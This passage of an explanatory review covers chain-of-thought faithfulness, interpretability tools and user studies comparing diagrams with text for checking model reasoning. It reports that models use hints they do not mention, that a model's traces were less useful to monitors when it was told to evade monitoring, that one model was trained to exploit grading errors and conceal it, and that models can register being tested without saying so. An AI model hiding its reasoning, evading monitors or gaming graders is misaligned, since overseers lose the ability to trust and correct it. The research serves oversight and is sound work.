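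The problems were also easy enough that both models solved all of them, so the models may not have needed most of the text they wrote. The targets came from the first 20 sentences, which contain a lot of setup. Levy and colleagues expect the same pattern in other domains but haven't tested it.

Participants' scores also differed widely between the models. They averaged 29% overall, but 37.8% on R1's traces and 20.9% on Qwen's, which is worse than guessing. For Qwen, the options that seemed plausible to participants must have been wrong unusually often. Qwen's wording may depend on less intuitive factors than R1's, or the questions about Qwen may have been harder.

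These objections weaken the conclusions about models more than those about readers. Someone who draws an arrow between two steps because one seems to follow from the other makes the same kind of judgement as the participants. The arrow may correctly show how an argument fits together without showing what the model used to write it.

### Planted hints

To find influences that a trace never mentions, researchers add a hint to the question, since deleting sentences from the trace can't reveal them. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) used this method before reasoning models existed. In one version, the correct option in the prompt's worked examples was always (A). The models became more likely to choose (A) on a new question, and their chains of thought justified the choice without mentioning the pattern.

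The same test would work on the problem about Betty's wallet. Suppose R1 reliably answers $5, and an experimenter adds a note that a maths professor thinks the answer is $20. If R1 then reliably answers $20, the note caused the change. The experimenter checks whether the trace mentions it and calculates:

mention rate = changed answers whose trace mentions using the hint ÷ all answers that changed to match the hint

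In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, added hints about the answer to reasoning models' prompts. They then measured how often the displayed reasoning included an acknowledgement of the hint when the model had used it. The average rate was 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

Other results vary widely. *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews an experiment in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than non-reasoning models, although it used only one kind of hint and one dataset. In another experiment it reviews, R1 solved 445 logic puzzles and acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A single mention rate would combine these very different results. R1 may mention a hint mainly when the hint conflicts with the rest of its working, since a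 hint that agrees leaves no conflict to resolve.

The faithfulness rate also depends on whether the experimenter checks the reasoning trace or the final answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines how faithfulness differs between the two, which matters because many users read only the answer.

A diagram can't show what its source text omits. If the professor's note led R1 to $20, the trace might leave out the note and contain a calculation in which the grandparents give $15, the same as the parents. A timeline of that trace would show the usual phases of setting up, solving and checking, with no sign that anything was missing. A reader who knew the arithmetic could find the wrong step but couldn't discover why it was there.

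### When the model needs to write its steps

Von Arx, Deng and colleagues (2025) at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argue in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* that a trace can be useful even if it doesn't mention a hint the model used. One reason is that a model can follow a note saying "the answer is $20" with almost no computation, so it doesn't need to write anything about it.

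A hint that takes work to use is more likely to show up in the trace than one that simply gives the answer. Suppose the hint says that the answer is the remainder when 7,919 × 13 is divided by 97. The remainder is 30, but a model would probably have to write out some of the calculation to find it, and anyone reading the trace would see that. *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025) concerns this distinction, where a monitor is a person or program that reads traces for signs of misbehaviour.

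This is a strong argument for reading traces on difficult tasks. It doesn't show that every written step mattered, or that the trace includes every influence. How much a model can do without writing also changes as models improve, so a task that needs written steps today may not need them in a later model.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model's traces are less useful to monitors than those of GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what its trace contains and is less likely to include incriminating information. Most of the evidence comes from tests where OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, so it doesn't show how often ordinary traces are misleading. OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden in ordinary-looking text and suggests that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that require less reasoning. This fits the argument about necessary steps,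 but OpenAI also concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading traces.

Changes to a model's architecture could make its reasoning traces less informative. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's use of looped transformers in Astra alarmed several safety experts. A looped transformer runs its data through the same layers more than once, so it can do more computation before writing the next token. The experts feared that other companies would take the technique further until people could no longer read a model's reasoning at all, though they did not claim that it had necessarily made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor.

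*LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) argues that reasoning happens in the network's internal activity. The latent and chain-of-thought views overlap more than the title implies, because internal reasoning can draw on text the model has already written.

### Summaries in place of traces

Many commercial products don't show users the model's raw reasoning trace. When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024, ChatGPT showed a model-written summary instead. OpenAI cited user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the raw traces as its reasons in *Learning to Reason with LLMs*.

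Companies have understandable reasons not to publish full reasoning traces. Few people want to read thousands of lines, and rivals could use the traces to train their own models. Publishing traces also gives a company an incentive to train its model to write presentable ones, which could make them less useful to monitors.

Building a diagram from a summary of the trace adds a step between the computation and the reader. One model writes the trace, a second condenses it, and a third may then label the summary, adding errors of the kind found in ReTrace and ReasoningLens. ReTrace lets readers who doubt a summary click through to R1's own lines, but readers can't do this if the product supplies only a summary.

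Some measurements lose their meaning when a tool works from a summary of the reasoning instead of the exact trace. A bar showing the share of text spent on checking would describe the summary, which might reduce five returns to the same doubt to one sentence. Researchers also can't run deletion or resampling tests, which require putting the exact trace back into the model and letting it continue. A diagram made from a summary can still be a convenient outline if it is labelled as an outline of the summary.

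### Reading words from the middle of the network

A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token position, which researchers call the residual stream. Every layer reads the list and updates it, and a final conversion turns the last version into next-token scores. The logit lens applies this conversion early, at a layer in the middle:

logit lens(h) = softmax(W × norm(h))

Here *h* is the list of numbers at that layer, norm rescales it, and W is the matrix that turns it into a score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores rank the tokens at each layer and position. The method assumes that the numbers mean the same thing partway through the network as at the end, which holds reasonably well in late layers but poorly in early ones.

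Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, correct for the difference with a method they call the Jacobian lens:

Jacobian lens(h) = softmax(W × norm(J × h)), where J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

The derivative measures how a small change in *h* would affect the final list at the same position and every later one. The researchers averaged it over many positions in 1,000 prompts to get one matrix J for each layer. The top words are therefore those that the numbers in *h* would, on average, make the model more likely to write now or later.

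Suppose the list had only two numbers, and the final conversion used the first to score "web" and the second to score "spider". If a middle layer holds (3, 1), the logit lens ranks "web" first. But if later layers usually swap the two numbers, J swaps them too, giving (1, 3), so the Jacobian lens ranks "spider" first.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". The Jacobian lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the output. Gurnee and colleagues then replaced the part of the model's activity that pointed towards "spider" with an equivalent part that pointed towards "ant", and left all other activity unchanged. The model's answer changed to "6".

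On 50 prompts with an unwritten intermediate step like this one, the swap produced the expected new answer 54% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answer itself, which suggests that the model used the concept before it had computed the answer. This helps address the objection that the "spider" direction might already contain some of the answer "8".

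Opus 4.5 also answered (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 correctly without writing any working. The lens showed 21, 42 and 49 reaching the top of the ranking at successively later layers. A display of the written trace would show none of these steps. The model handled two intermediate results internally, which also illustrates why the range of problems that need written steps can change.

### Words that appear without being used

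A swap test is necessary because a word can appear in the readout without affecting the task. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage and asked it to do several things with it. They then repeated each task while exchanging "Spanish" for "French" in the model's internal activity:

| Task | Original response | Response after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
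| Name a famous author in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether a French sentence interrupts the passage | Yes | Yes |

"Spanish" appeared in the readout for every kind of task, but swapping it affected only the first four rows. This suggests that the word was not guiding the output in the continuation task, although a reader who saw it there would reasonably think it was.

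A word's absence from the readout doesn't show that the model lacks the information. When the model continued a passage with lines of a fixed width, it broke them at about the right column, but no numbers appeared in the readout. Numbers appeared when the researchers asked how long a line was. The model was evidently using information about length in both cases.

The lens also relies on an average, linear estimate of effects that can vary with the text, and its basic form shows only concepts that correspond to a single token. Readouts from roughly the first third of the network are mostly uninterpretable, and those from the last few layers mainly predict the next token. The sparse set of word directions that Gurnee and colleagues study accounts for at most 10% of the variation in internal activity, although it has a disproportionate effect on tasks like the spider question.

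The interactive display has a table of top-ranked words for every layer and position. Users can pin words and follow their rankings on a heatmap. They choose which words to pin and how to connect them, so two people could interpret the same table differently. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), written for a wider audience, opens with a comparison to conscious thought. The comparison makes the idea easier to grasp but may encourage people to read the words as a complete train of thought. The technical paper takes no position on whether models have experiences.

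*Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar projection to each token of a chain of thought. Wang, He and colleagues train a classifier on the resulting features to detect where reasoning becomes unfaithful, and they report that the method generalises to different datasets and types of model. Such a detector could mark passages in a trace that deserve a closer look. But it must be trained on examples already judged faithful or unfaithful, so any flaws in those judgements affect which passages it marks.

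### Attribution graphs

Attribution graphs draw the connections from one concept to the next, which a list of words for each layer doesn't show. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) build these graphs from a "replacement model", in which a cross-layer transcoder replaces the network's multilayer perceptrons, the parts that process information within each token position. The transcoder approximates their output using features that people can interpret more easily, such as one that is active for text about Texas.

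The graph's nodes are the input tokens, the active features, the possible outputs and error nodes, which represent whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. The number on each link is the direct effect of one node on another. The open-source library *circuit-tracer* can calculate these effects for models with public weights.

For the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", the score for "Austin" might have these sources, with invented numbers:

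| Source | Direct effect on "Austin" | Running share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Features for Texas | 0.8 | 44% |
| Features for capital cities | 0.5 | 72% |
| Error nodes | 0.3 | 89% |
| The word "Dallas" itself | 0.2 | 100% |

A full graph can have thousands of nodes, so the software prunes it. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) uses a node threshold of 0.8 for this prompt. Put simply, the software keeps the largest sources until they cover 80% of the influence. The first three rows would stay and the direct link from "Dallas" would disappear, so the reader would see only the path from Dallas to Texas to Austin.

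Someone also has to name the features and group related ones, usually after looking at texts that activate them. Users can add these names and groups in *circuit-tracer*'s browser display. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* automates the grouping based on how features respond to additional prompts. This saves work and makes the procedure more consistent, but a label such as "Texas" is still an interpretation of a pattern of activity.

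A researcher can test the graph's explanation by changing the features and observing the model's answer. If the path through Texas is right, suppressing the Texas features and activating those for California should change the answer to "Sacramento". The automated method compares its swaps with random ones of matched size, since a large enough disturbance could change the answer for unrelated reasons. A successful swap would support the Texas step but wouldn't show that the graph includes every route to "Austin".

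The original graphs also treat attention patterns as fixed, so they can show that information moved from "Dallas" to the end of the prompt, but not why attention moved it there. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to explain attention patterns.

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) says that the graphs "(partially) reveal" a model's internal steps. The qualification matters because even an accurate replacement model can reach the same output through somewhat different steps. Researchers from five organisations have replicated and extended the work, with results published on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the internal features of models. The same page offers a two-part video series, "Attribution Graphs for Dummies", which suggests that experts expect newcomers to need some teaching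 to understand the graphs.

### Descriptions written by another model

Anthropic's natural language autoencoders replace the graph with prose. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two models together. A verbaliser turns the internal numbers at one token into a few short paragraphs, and a reconstructor tries to recover the numbers from those paragraphs alone. Their score is:

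variance explained = 1 − (average squared reconstruction error ÷ average squared distance from the mean)

A score of 1 means perfect recovery, and 0 means recovery no better than always guessing the average. The finished systems score between 0.6 and 0.8. At 0.7, the reconstruction error is 30% of the error from guessing the average. A high score shows that the text contains information about the numbers, but the training doesn't reward the text for being true or even readable.

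The readability comes from an earlier stage, in which the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 read pieces of text and describe what a language model "must be 'thinking about'" when predicting the next token. They used these descriptions to prepare both models for the main training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. The finished descriptions may therefore reflect Claude Opus 4.5's expectations about how another model works, as well as the activity they describe.

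Editing the descriptions provides a causal test of whether they match the model's computation. Claude Opus 4.6 had to finish a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description at the end of that line mentioned "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and altered related words to match, then used the reconstructor to turn the difference between the two descriptions into a change in the model's internal activity. The model then often ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house", but the procedure worked only about half the time and some endings were incoherent.

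A second test is more convincing because the edited word didn't name the desired output. A system prompt indicated that the model would get a reward for even numbers, but the user had asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made the model give odd numbers more often than a random change did. However, the original behaviour was fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

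The descriptions also contain many false claims. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the text never mentioned. Broad claims about a text's theme were more reliable than specific details, and claims that recurred at several tokens were more likely to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend reading the descriptions for repeated themes. But they could establish these patterns only for claims about the input, which can be checked against the text. Readers usually care more about claims about what the model was inferring, which cannot be checked this way.

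The researchers tested one such claim indirectly, by looking for descriptions that mentioned the model was being tested. In ten of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of the model's responses had at least one such description among 50 sampled tokens. In seven of those ten, the model's own text never mentioned a test. Rewriting prompts to look more realistic left the rate the same or lowered it, as the researchers predicted. This is decent evidence that the descriptions can reveal something a trace omits, although the percentages don't measure how strongly the model represents being tested.

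The computation required also limits the method. Each description takes about 500 tokens, so reading every position becomes impractical in traces longer than roughly 10,000 tokens. The average mathematical trace from the small R1-family model that Felder and colleagues cite is longer than that, so a designer would have to choose which parts of a long trace to describe.

### Who reads the internal displays

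No published experiment appears to have measured how well people understand lens readouts, attribution graphs or the output of natural language autoencoders. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) says that earlier tools, including attribution graphs, "don't speak for themselves". The autoencoders produce prose, which is easier to read, but nobody seems to have tested whether readers can tell its true claims from its false ones.

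In the nearest practical test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as an agent to investigate a model that other researchers had trained to exploit errors in its grading system and hide that it was doing so. With autoencoder descriptions, the agent could identify the cause of this behaviour even without access to the training data, while a tool based on sparse features gave no reliable advantage. Another Claude model graded the agent's reports, after two researchers had calibrated the grading on 22 of them.

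An agent can search hundreds of descriptions for a repeated theme, while people may read a few and remember the most striking one. Fluent prose may not help them. In Feldhus and colleagues' experiment, the format people found most helpful for news items led to their worst predictions.

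## Experiments comparing diagrams with text

Three teams have run controlled experiments on whether format affects how well people check written reasoning, and their results appear to conflict. In one experiment, students found more planted mistakes with a graph than with plain text. In another, online participants followed fewer wrong answers with argument maps, but only on verbal problems. In the third, readers located errors best in an ordinary chain of thought. Much of the conflict comes from differences in what the teams compared and how they counted mistakes.

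### Checking sums with a graph, code or text

Zhou and colleagues, a different team from the one behind *Landscape of Thoughts*, asked undergraduates at two American universities to check solutions to GSM8K problems. Each student saw ten solutions in one format, judged whether each was correct, and had to name the wrong step in any they judged incorrect. The researchers excluded four of the 129 students because they averaged under 20 or over 400 seconds per question, which left 125.

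The study compared four formats:

- Plain chain of thought showed the solution as paragraphs of text.
- iCoT divided the text into blocks that students could step through with playback buttons.
- iPoT showed lines resembling a computer program, each of which defined or updated a variable.
- iGraph drew the given numbers, intermediate values and result as nodes from left to right, joined by the operations between them, with explanatory text underneath.

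In the problem about Betty's wallet, iGraph could link the parents' $15 to the grandparents' $30 with an arrow for doubling. If someone had changed the $30 to $45, the reader would see the wrong value next to the $15 it was calculated from, whereas in a paragraph they would have to find both numbers first.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the solutions with tags for facts, steps, formulas, calculations and variables. A language model then combined the tagged text with a fixed template for each format. Zhou and colleagues made 50 correct solutions and 450 faulty ones, which covered nine types of error, such as a wrong calculation, a missing step or a confused unit. The tags were written with the solutions, so this method didn't need the annotating model that ReasoningLens uses to work out the structure of a finished trace.

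| Average result | Plain text | iCoT | iPoT | iGraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions judged correctly | 73.5% | 80.6% | 82.5% | 85.6% |
| Wrong step identified | 66.1% | 79.3% | 80.1% | 85.2% |
| Seconds per question | 64.7 | 59.5 | 60.1 | 57.9 |

Readers were significantly better at judging solutions and finding the step with all three interactive formats than with plain text. The evidence is strong for iGraph (p = 0.003 for judging solutions and p < 0.001 for finding the step) but borderline for iCoT (p = 0.047 and 0.045). The interactive formats did not differ significantly from one another in how well readers judged solutions.

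iCoT is also text, but like the other interactive formats, it placed the problem beside the solution, summarised the key quantities, gave each variable its own colour and provided playback buttons. Plain text had none of these aids. Adding them to text accounts for 7.1 points of iGraph's 12.1-point advantage over plain text, and the remaining 5 points, the difference between iCoT and iGraph, could be due to chance. The experiment is therefore better evidence for the combined aids than for drawing the reasoning as a graph.

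The summary may have helped particularly with errors in which the solution used a number that wasn't in the problem, because students could compare the solution with the summary. The researchers had planted the errors, so the summary presumably listed the right numbers. If a model had made such an error itself by misreading the problem, its summary might contain the same wrong number, and the comparison would not reveal it.

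According to the abstract, the interactive formats were faster, but none of the pairwise time differences was significant. Students took 6.8 seconds less with iGraph than with plain text, and the standard deviation in each group was around 40 seconds.

The published statistics also have problems. The paper gives the same overall test result, H(3) = 13.12 with p = 0.004, for judging solutions, finding the wrong step and time taken. Three different outcomes would almost never produce the same figure, so at least two of these are probably copying errors. One pairwise result, U = 300.8, is impossible because U is always a multiple of 0.5. The advantage of iGraph over plain text is large enough that it may well remain after correction, but the borderline results for iCoT deserve less confidence.

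### When nine solutions in ten are wrong

Each student saw nine incorrect solutions, one for each type of error, and only one correct solution. Someone who answered "incorrect" every time would have scored 90%, which is higher than the average in any of the four groups. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance and explain that a balanced test covering every error type would have needed 18 questions, which they considered too tiring.

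The students clearly didn't reject everything, but a score of this kind still rewards suspicion. Signal detection theory, a standard method for analysing yes-or-no judgements, separates a person's ability to tell faulty solutions from sound ones from their readiness to report an error:

sensitivity = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

criterion = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The hit rate is the share of faulty solutions that a person reports as faulty. The function z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A person with a lower criterion is more willing to report an error.

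The table applies this to three invented groups of readers:

| Readers | Hits | False alarms | Sensitivity | Criterion | Accuracy, 9 in 10 faulty | Accuracy, half faulty | Accuracy, 1 in 10 faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 69% | 31% | 1 | 0 | 69% | 69% | 69% |
| More suspicious | 84% | 50% | 1 | −0.5 | 81% | 67% | 53% |
| Better at telling | 84% | 16% | 2 | 0 | 84% | 84% | 84% |

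The suspicious readers are no better than the baseline group at distinguishing faulty solutions from sound ones. Their accuracy is still 12 points higher, about as large a gain as the one from iGraph, because nine in ten solutions are faulty. If only one in ten were faulty, the same readers would score 16 points below the baseline. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) points out that people who trust every answer are right most of the time when most solutions are sound.

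Each student saw one correct solution, which gives roughly 31 per format, so the study can't show reliably whether the interactive formats increased false alarms. Zhou and colleagues' claim that these formats promote more appropriate reliance also needs better evidence that people would accept correct solutions.

The localisation scores are more convincing. A student who rejected every solution would still have to name the wrong step, and because the solutions had four to seven steps, a guess would be right only about 14% to 25% of the time. The rise from 66.1% to 85.2% is therefore good evidence that people found mistakes more easily with iGraph than with plain text. Some of the gain could still arise because students with iGraph were more willing than students with plain text to name steps they only half suspected.

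Zhou and colleagues also compared the formats on each type of error and found no significant differences. They conclude that the benefit generalises across error types. With so few judgements per type and format, the test could detect only large differences, so it can't show whether the benefit is general or confined to a few types.

### How Graphionale builds its argument maps

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Graphionale*, made a fairer comparison by giving the graph and text groups the same content. The graph is an argument map, a diagram in which claims support or oppose other claims. GPT-5.4 produces it from a question and a chosen answer:

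1. The model writes premises, intermediate conclusions and a final conclusion, each as a full sentence with a single claim.
2. It links the claims and marks each link as support or objection. An objection can count against a rival answer, which then counts against the conclusion.
3. It shortens each claim to a subject, a relation and an object, such as "5am–6am", "walking toward" and "Statue of Liberty", or to a brief label.
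4. The program draws the map. Readers can hover over a node to see the full sentence and can expand or collapse branches.

GPT-5.4 writes the text version from the same map, as prose with headings and bullet points. Both versions therefore contain the same claims, and the text is organised much like an ordinary chatbot's answer.

The argument in the map starts from a given answer. For the faulty explanations, the researchers picked wrong answers at random and had GPT-5.4 argue for them. The map justifies an answer without recording how a model reached it, like the defence of the sugar cube in the riddle from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Participants' results therefore measure how well they can judge an argument, but not how well they understand a model's computation.

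The text group could read everything at once, whereas the graph group had to hover over nodes to see the full sentences. The wording of the text may also have favoured the graph. Wang and colleagues' instructions asked for connecting words such as "because" and "therefore", and for an explanation in which "the logic feels intuitive". When the answer was wrong, smooth prose could have hidden a gap in the reasoning that the graph would have left visible, so some of the graph's advantage might come from text that made mistakes unusually convincing.

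### Four measures of trust

The main experiment had 204 online participants. Each worked on either verbal problems, such as deducing the order of seven objects, or visual puzzles, which involved completing a grid of shapes. They saw explanations as either graphs or text, making four groups of 46 to 57 people. On each of 15 questions, participants gave their own answer, read the explanation and then gave a final answer. Ten explanations supported the right answer and five supported a wrong one.

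Wang and colleagues calculated four measures from the final answers:

appropriate trust = (right answers accepted + wrong answers rejected) ÷ all questions

over-trust = wrong answers followed ÷ questions where the AI was wrong

under-trust = right answers rejected ÷ questions where the AI was right

error correction = wrong answers replaced with the right one ÷ questions where the AI was wrong

Suppose a participant accepts eight of the ten right answers and two of the five wrong ones. She rejects the other three wrong answers and corrects two of them. Her appropriate trust is 11 out of 15, or 73%. Her over-trust is 40%, under-trust is 20% and error correction is 40%. Someone who accepted every answer would still score 67% for appropriate trust.

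None of these measures requires participants to find the flaw in an explanation. A participant who worked out the right answer beforehand and ignored the explanation would get a perfect score. A participant who had already chosen the same wrong answer the explanation gave would count as over-trusting, even if the explanation had not influenced them.

### Graphs on verbal and visual problems

The table shows how the graph groups differed from the text groups, in percentage points. The paper plots some of these effects without printing the numbers, so the values marked "about" are estimates from its regression coefficients.

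| Difference, graph minus text | All verbal problems | Hard verbal problems | Visual puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-trust | −14.4 | −19.9 | about +11 |
| Error correction | +12.7 | +18.2 | −23.3 |
| Under-trust | about +3 | – | +18.6 |
| Appropriate trust | about +3 | +5.7 | −16.5 |

On verbal problems, people given graphs followed significantly fewer wrong answers and corrected more of them. Appropriate trust improved much less because only a third of the explanations were wrong, and even on hard problems the gain was not quite significant (p = 0.064). The paper's statement that graphs "improve trust calibration for verbal reasoning" is therefore true of how people handled wrong answers, but the evidence that they made better decisions overall is weak.

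Wang and colleagues report that the graph helped only on hard problems. Each participant saw one easy question with a wrong explanation, so the measure of their over-trust on easy questions depends on that single item. The analysis allowed for differences between participants but not between questions. With only five wrong explanations per task, one or two unusual ones could strongly affect the results.

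The researchers also measured need for cognition, meaning how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. In the full analysis, graphs reduced over-trust more among people with a higher need for cognition, but also increased their under-trust more. Their advantage in appropriate trust and error correction was not significant. Greater suspicion would produce this pattern, since suspicious readers reject more right answers as well as more wrong ones. When the researchers split the verbal groups at the median need-for-cognition score, over-trust fell by 19.5 points in the high-scoring half and did not change reliably in the other half. This result suggests, but doesn't establish, that graphs help only people who enjoy effortful thinking.

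Graphs were clearly harmful on the visual puzzles at both levels of difficulty. Wang and colleagues suggest that the graphs created a false sense of understanding and made flawed explanations more credible. But people rejected significantly more right answers, while the rise in over-trust was not significant. If the graphs had mainly made explanations more credible, people should have accepted right answers more often.

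Confusion seems a better explanation. A node might describe how the shapes change in size across a row, but the reader still has to look back at the picture to check. Participants, including many in the text group, asked for highlights on the original images. Participants with graphs spent less time on each puzzle, 28.2 seconds against 36.7, although they found the task more demanding. Perhaps some of them gave up on the graph and kept their own answer.

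### Six ways to lay out reasoning in words

Lim and colleagues compared only text formats, so their experiment is about the structure of an explanation rather than diagrams. GPT-5 answered each problem in six formats: a direct answer, a plain chain of thought, self-consistency, Least-to-Most (which breaks a problem into easier subproblems), Plan-and-Solve (which writes out a plan before following it), and Buffer of Thoughts (which fills in a reusable template). The researchers kept only the 27 of 140 candidate problems that GPT-5 had answered correctly in every format.

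Each of the 50 participants saw all six formats. The percentages in the paper rest on small numbers of judgements, which an appendix lists. The brackets give 95% Wilson intervals, an inference from those counts that the paper does not report:

| Format | Errors detected | Correct step, among people who named one | False alarms | Votes for most helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chain of thought | 22 of 24 | 21 of 22, 95.5% (78–99%) | 2 of 26, 7.7% (2–24%) | 11 |
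| Least-to-Most | 24 of 26 | 19 of 21, 90.5% (71–97%) | 5 of 24, 20.8% (9–40%) | 11 |
| Self-consistency | 43 of 46 | 30 of 41, 73.2% (58–84%) | 13 of 104, 12.5% (7–20%) | 0 |
| Direct answer | 25 of 26 | 15 of 25, 60.0% (41–77%) | 3 of 24, 12.5% (4–31%) | 3 |
| Plan-and-Solve | 23 of 24 | 12 of 21, 57.1% (37–76%) | 5 of 26, 19.2% (9–38%) | 13 |
| Buffer of Thoughts | 26 of 27 | 12 of 23, 52.2% (33–71%) | 4 of 23, 17.4% (7–37%) | 7 |

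The other five participants saw no difference in helpfulness. The intervals for self-consistency are too narrow because each participant judged several chains in that format.

Plain chain of thought had the best localisation and the fewest false alarms, but it had only three fewer false alarms than Plan-and-Solve (exact test, p = 0.42). Lim and colleagues also count "I cannot determine" as a false alarm when the trace is correct, although a person who chooses it may be unsure. These results therefore give little support to the claim that people's preferred formats cause more false alarms.

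A signal detection analysis leads to much the same conclusion. Sensitivity is nearly the same for plain chain of thought (about 2.8) and Plan-and-Solve (about 2.6). The criterion is about 0 for plain chain of thought and −0.4 for Plan-and-Solve, so any real difference in detection may come from readiness to report errors.

If a larger study confirmed the false-alarm rates, they would matter most when errors are rare. If one trace in ten were faulty, about 57% of the errors that people reported in plain chains of thought would be in faulty traces, compared with 36% for Plan-and-Solve. People reading Plan-and-Solve traces would waste more of their time checking sound reasoning, although they would detect a similar share of the faulty traces.

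The difference in localisation is much larger. Across all faulty traces, including those where nobody named a step, readers found the right step in 21 of 24 cases with plain chain of thought and 12 of 24 with Plan-and-Solve. An exact test gives p = 0.01, which would be fairly strong evidence for a single comparison but is weaker here because this pair is the most striking of 15 possible pairs.

The number of planted errors is a bigger concern. For most formats, Lim and colleagues put errors into six traces and only about four people judged each one, so a single confusing error could lower a format's score considerably. Of the 12 people who found the right step in Plan-and-Solve, none chose the right type of error, compared with 10 of 21 for plain chain of thought. This suggests something odd about those errors or the available answers. The mix of problems also differed between formats, because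 the researchers planted errors in factual questions only for Least-to-Most and Buffer of Thoughts.

The evidence is also weak for Lim and colleagues' claim that structure helps people recognise shifts in reasoning. Participants reported a shift in 58% of plain chains of thought, 60% of Plan-and-Solve traces and 64% of Buffer of Thoughts traces. The rate for Least-to-Most was slightly lower than for plain chains of thought. These figures count anyone who named a step, whether or not the reasoning changed there.

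### Why the results differ

| | Zhou and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | Lim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 125 undergraduates | 204 people online | 50 people recruited in university classes |
| Comparison | Interactive formats with plain text | Argument maps with organised text | Six text formats |
| What was wrong | One planted error, from nine types | An argument for a wrong answer | One planted error, from two types |
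| Share of faulty items | 90% | 33% | About half for most formats |
| Typical length | 4–7 steps | A small map or its text version | 3.8 steps on average |

Lim and colleagues' findings don't contradict the other two, because written plans and arrows between numbers are different kinds of structure. A plan adds text that readers have to check and may leave them unsure whether a mistake belongs to the plan or the solution, whereas an arrow can save them from searching for the number a calculation used. Their results also don't show that simpler formats are always better, since Least-to-Most has plenty of structure too, and people located errors in it almost as well as in plain chain of thought.

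Readers of plain text also scored very differently in the two studies of planted errors. Zhou and colleagues' students identified the wrong step 66% of the time. Lim and colleagues' participants did so in 88% of faulty chains of thought, or 95.5% counting only people who named a step. That gap is at least as large as the gain from iGraph. Lim and colleagues used shorter solutions and only two types of error, which probably made the task easier. If readers can already find almost every mistake, even a very good diagram can only slightly improve their scores.

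The baseline also affects the size of the benefit. Zhou and colleagues' plain text lacked the summaries and colours of the interactive versions, whereas Wang and colleagues' text had headings and bullet points. Comparing iGraph with iCoT is closer to Wang and colleagues' design, and the graph's advantage in that comparison was not significant.

Wang and colleagues draw on Larkin and Simon's 1987 work on diagrams to explain why their results differed between verbal and visual problems. In that account, a diagram helps when its structure matches the structure of the problem. In a verbal problem about the order of seven objects, the answer follows from a chain of statements, which an argument map can show directly. A visual puzzle depends on shapes and positions, which the map turns into statements. This explanation fits the results, including iGraph's success with sums, but Wang and colleagues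 tested only one kind of graph and accept that marks placed directly on the picture might work better.

The type of error could also account for some of the split. Before the main experiment, two researchers examined 60 maps that argued for wrong answers. Half contained a faulty inference, which was most common in the verbal problems, and 43% contained false evidence, especially in the visual puzzles. Arrows expose a faulty inference by showing the reader which claims it rests on. But if a premise misdescribes the picture, the conclusion can be wrong even when every arrow is sensible. Researchers would need to plant both types of error in both kinds of problem to separate the effect of the error from that of the task. Error type wouldn't explain why people with graphs rejected so many right answers on visual puzzles, so the mismatch between map and picture probably matters as well.

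None of these experiments used traces anywhere near 15,000 tokens long, the kind for which designers say people need diagrams. A graph might be more useful for traces of that length because readers can't remember where every number came from, or less useful because it would contain hundreds of nodes. *When the Chain Breaks* evaluates its tool, ReasonDiag, with a technical test, two case studies and interviews with 16 people. Interviews can show whether people consider the views useful, but not whether the views help them find more mistakes than text would.

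### Preferred formats and effective formats

In Zhou and colleagues' study, ratings and performance mostly agreed. Students rated iGraph highest for understanding, finding errors and overall satisfaction, but they rated iPoT the most engaging and iCoT the best way to study maths in future. Each student saw only one format, so none of them chose between formats, and the paper's claim that users prefer iGraph is based on comparing different groups' ratings.

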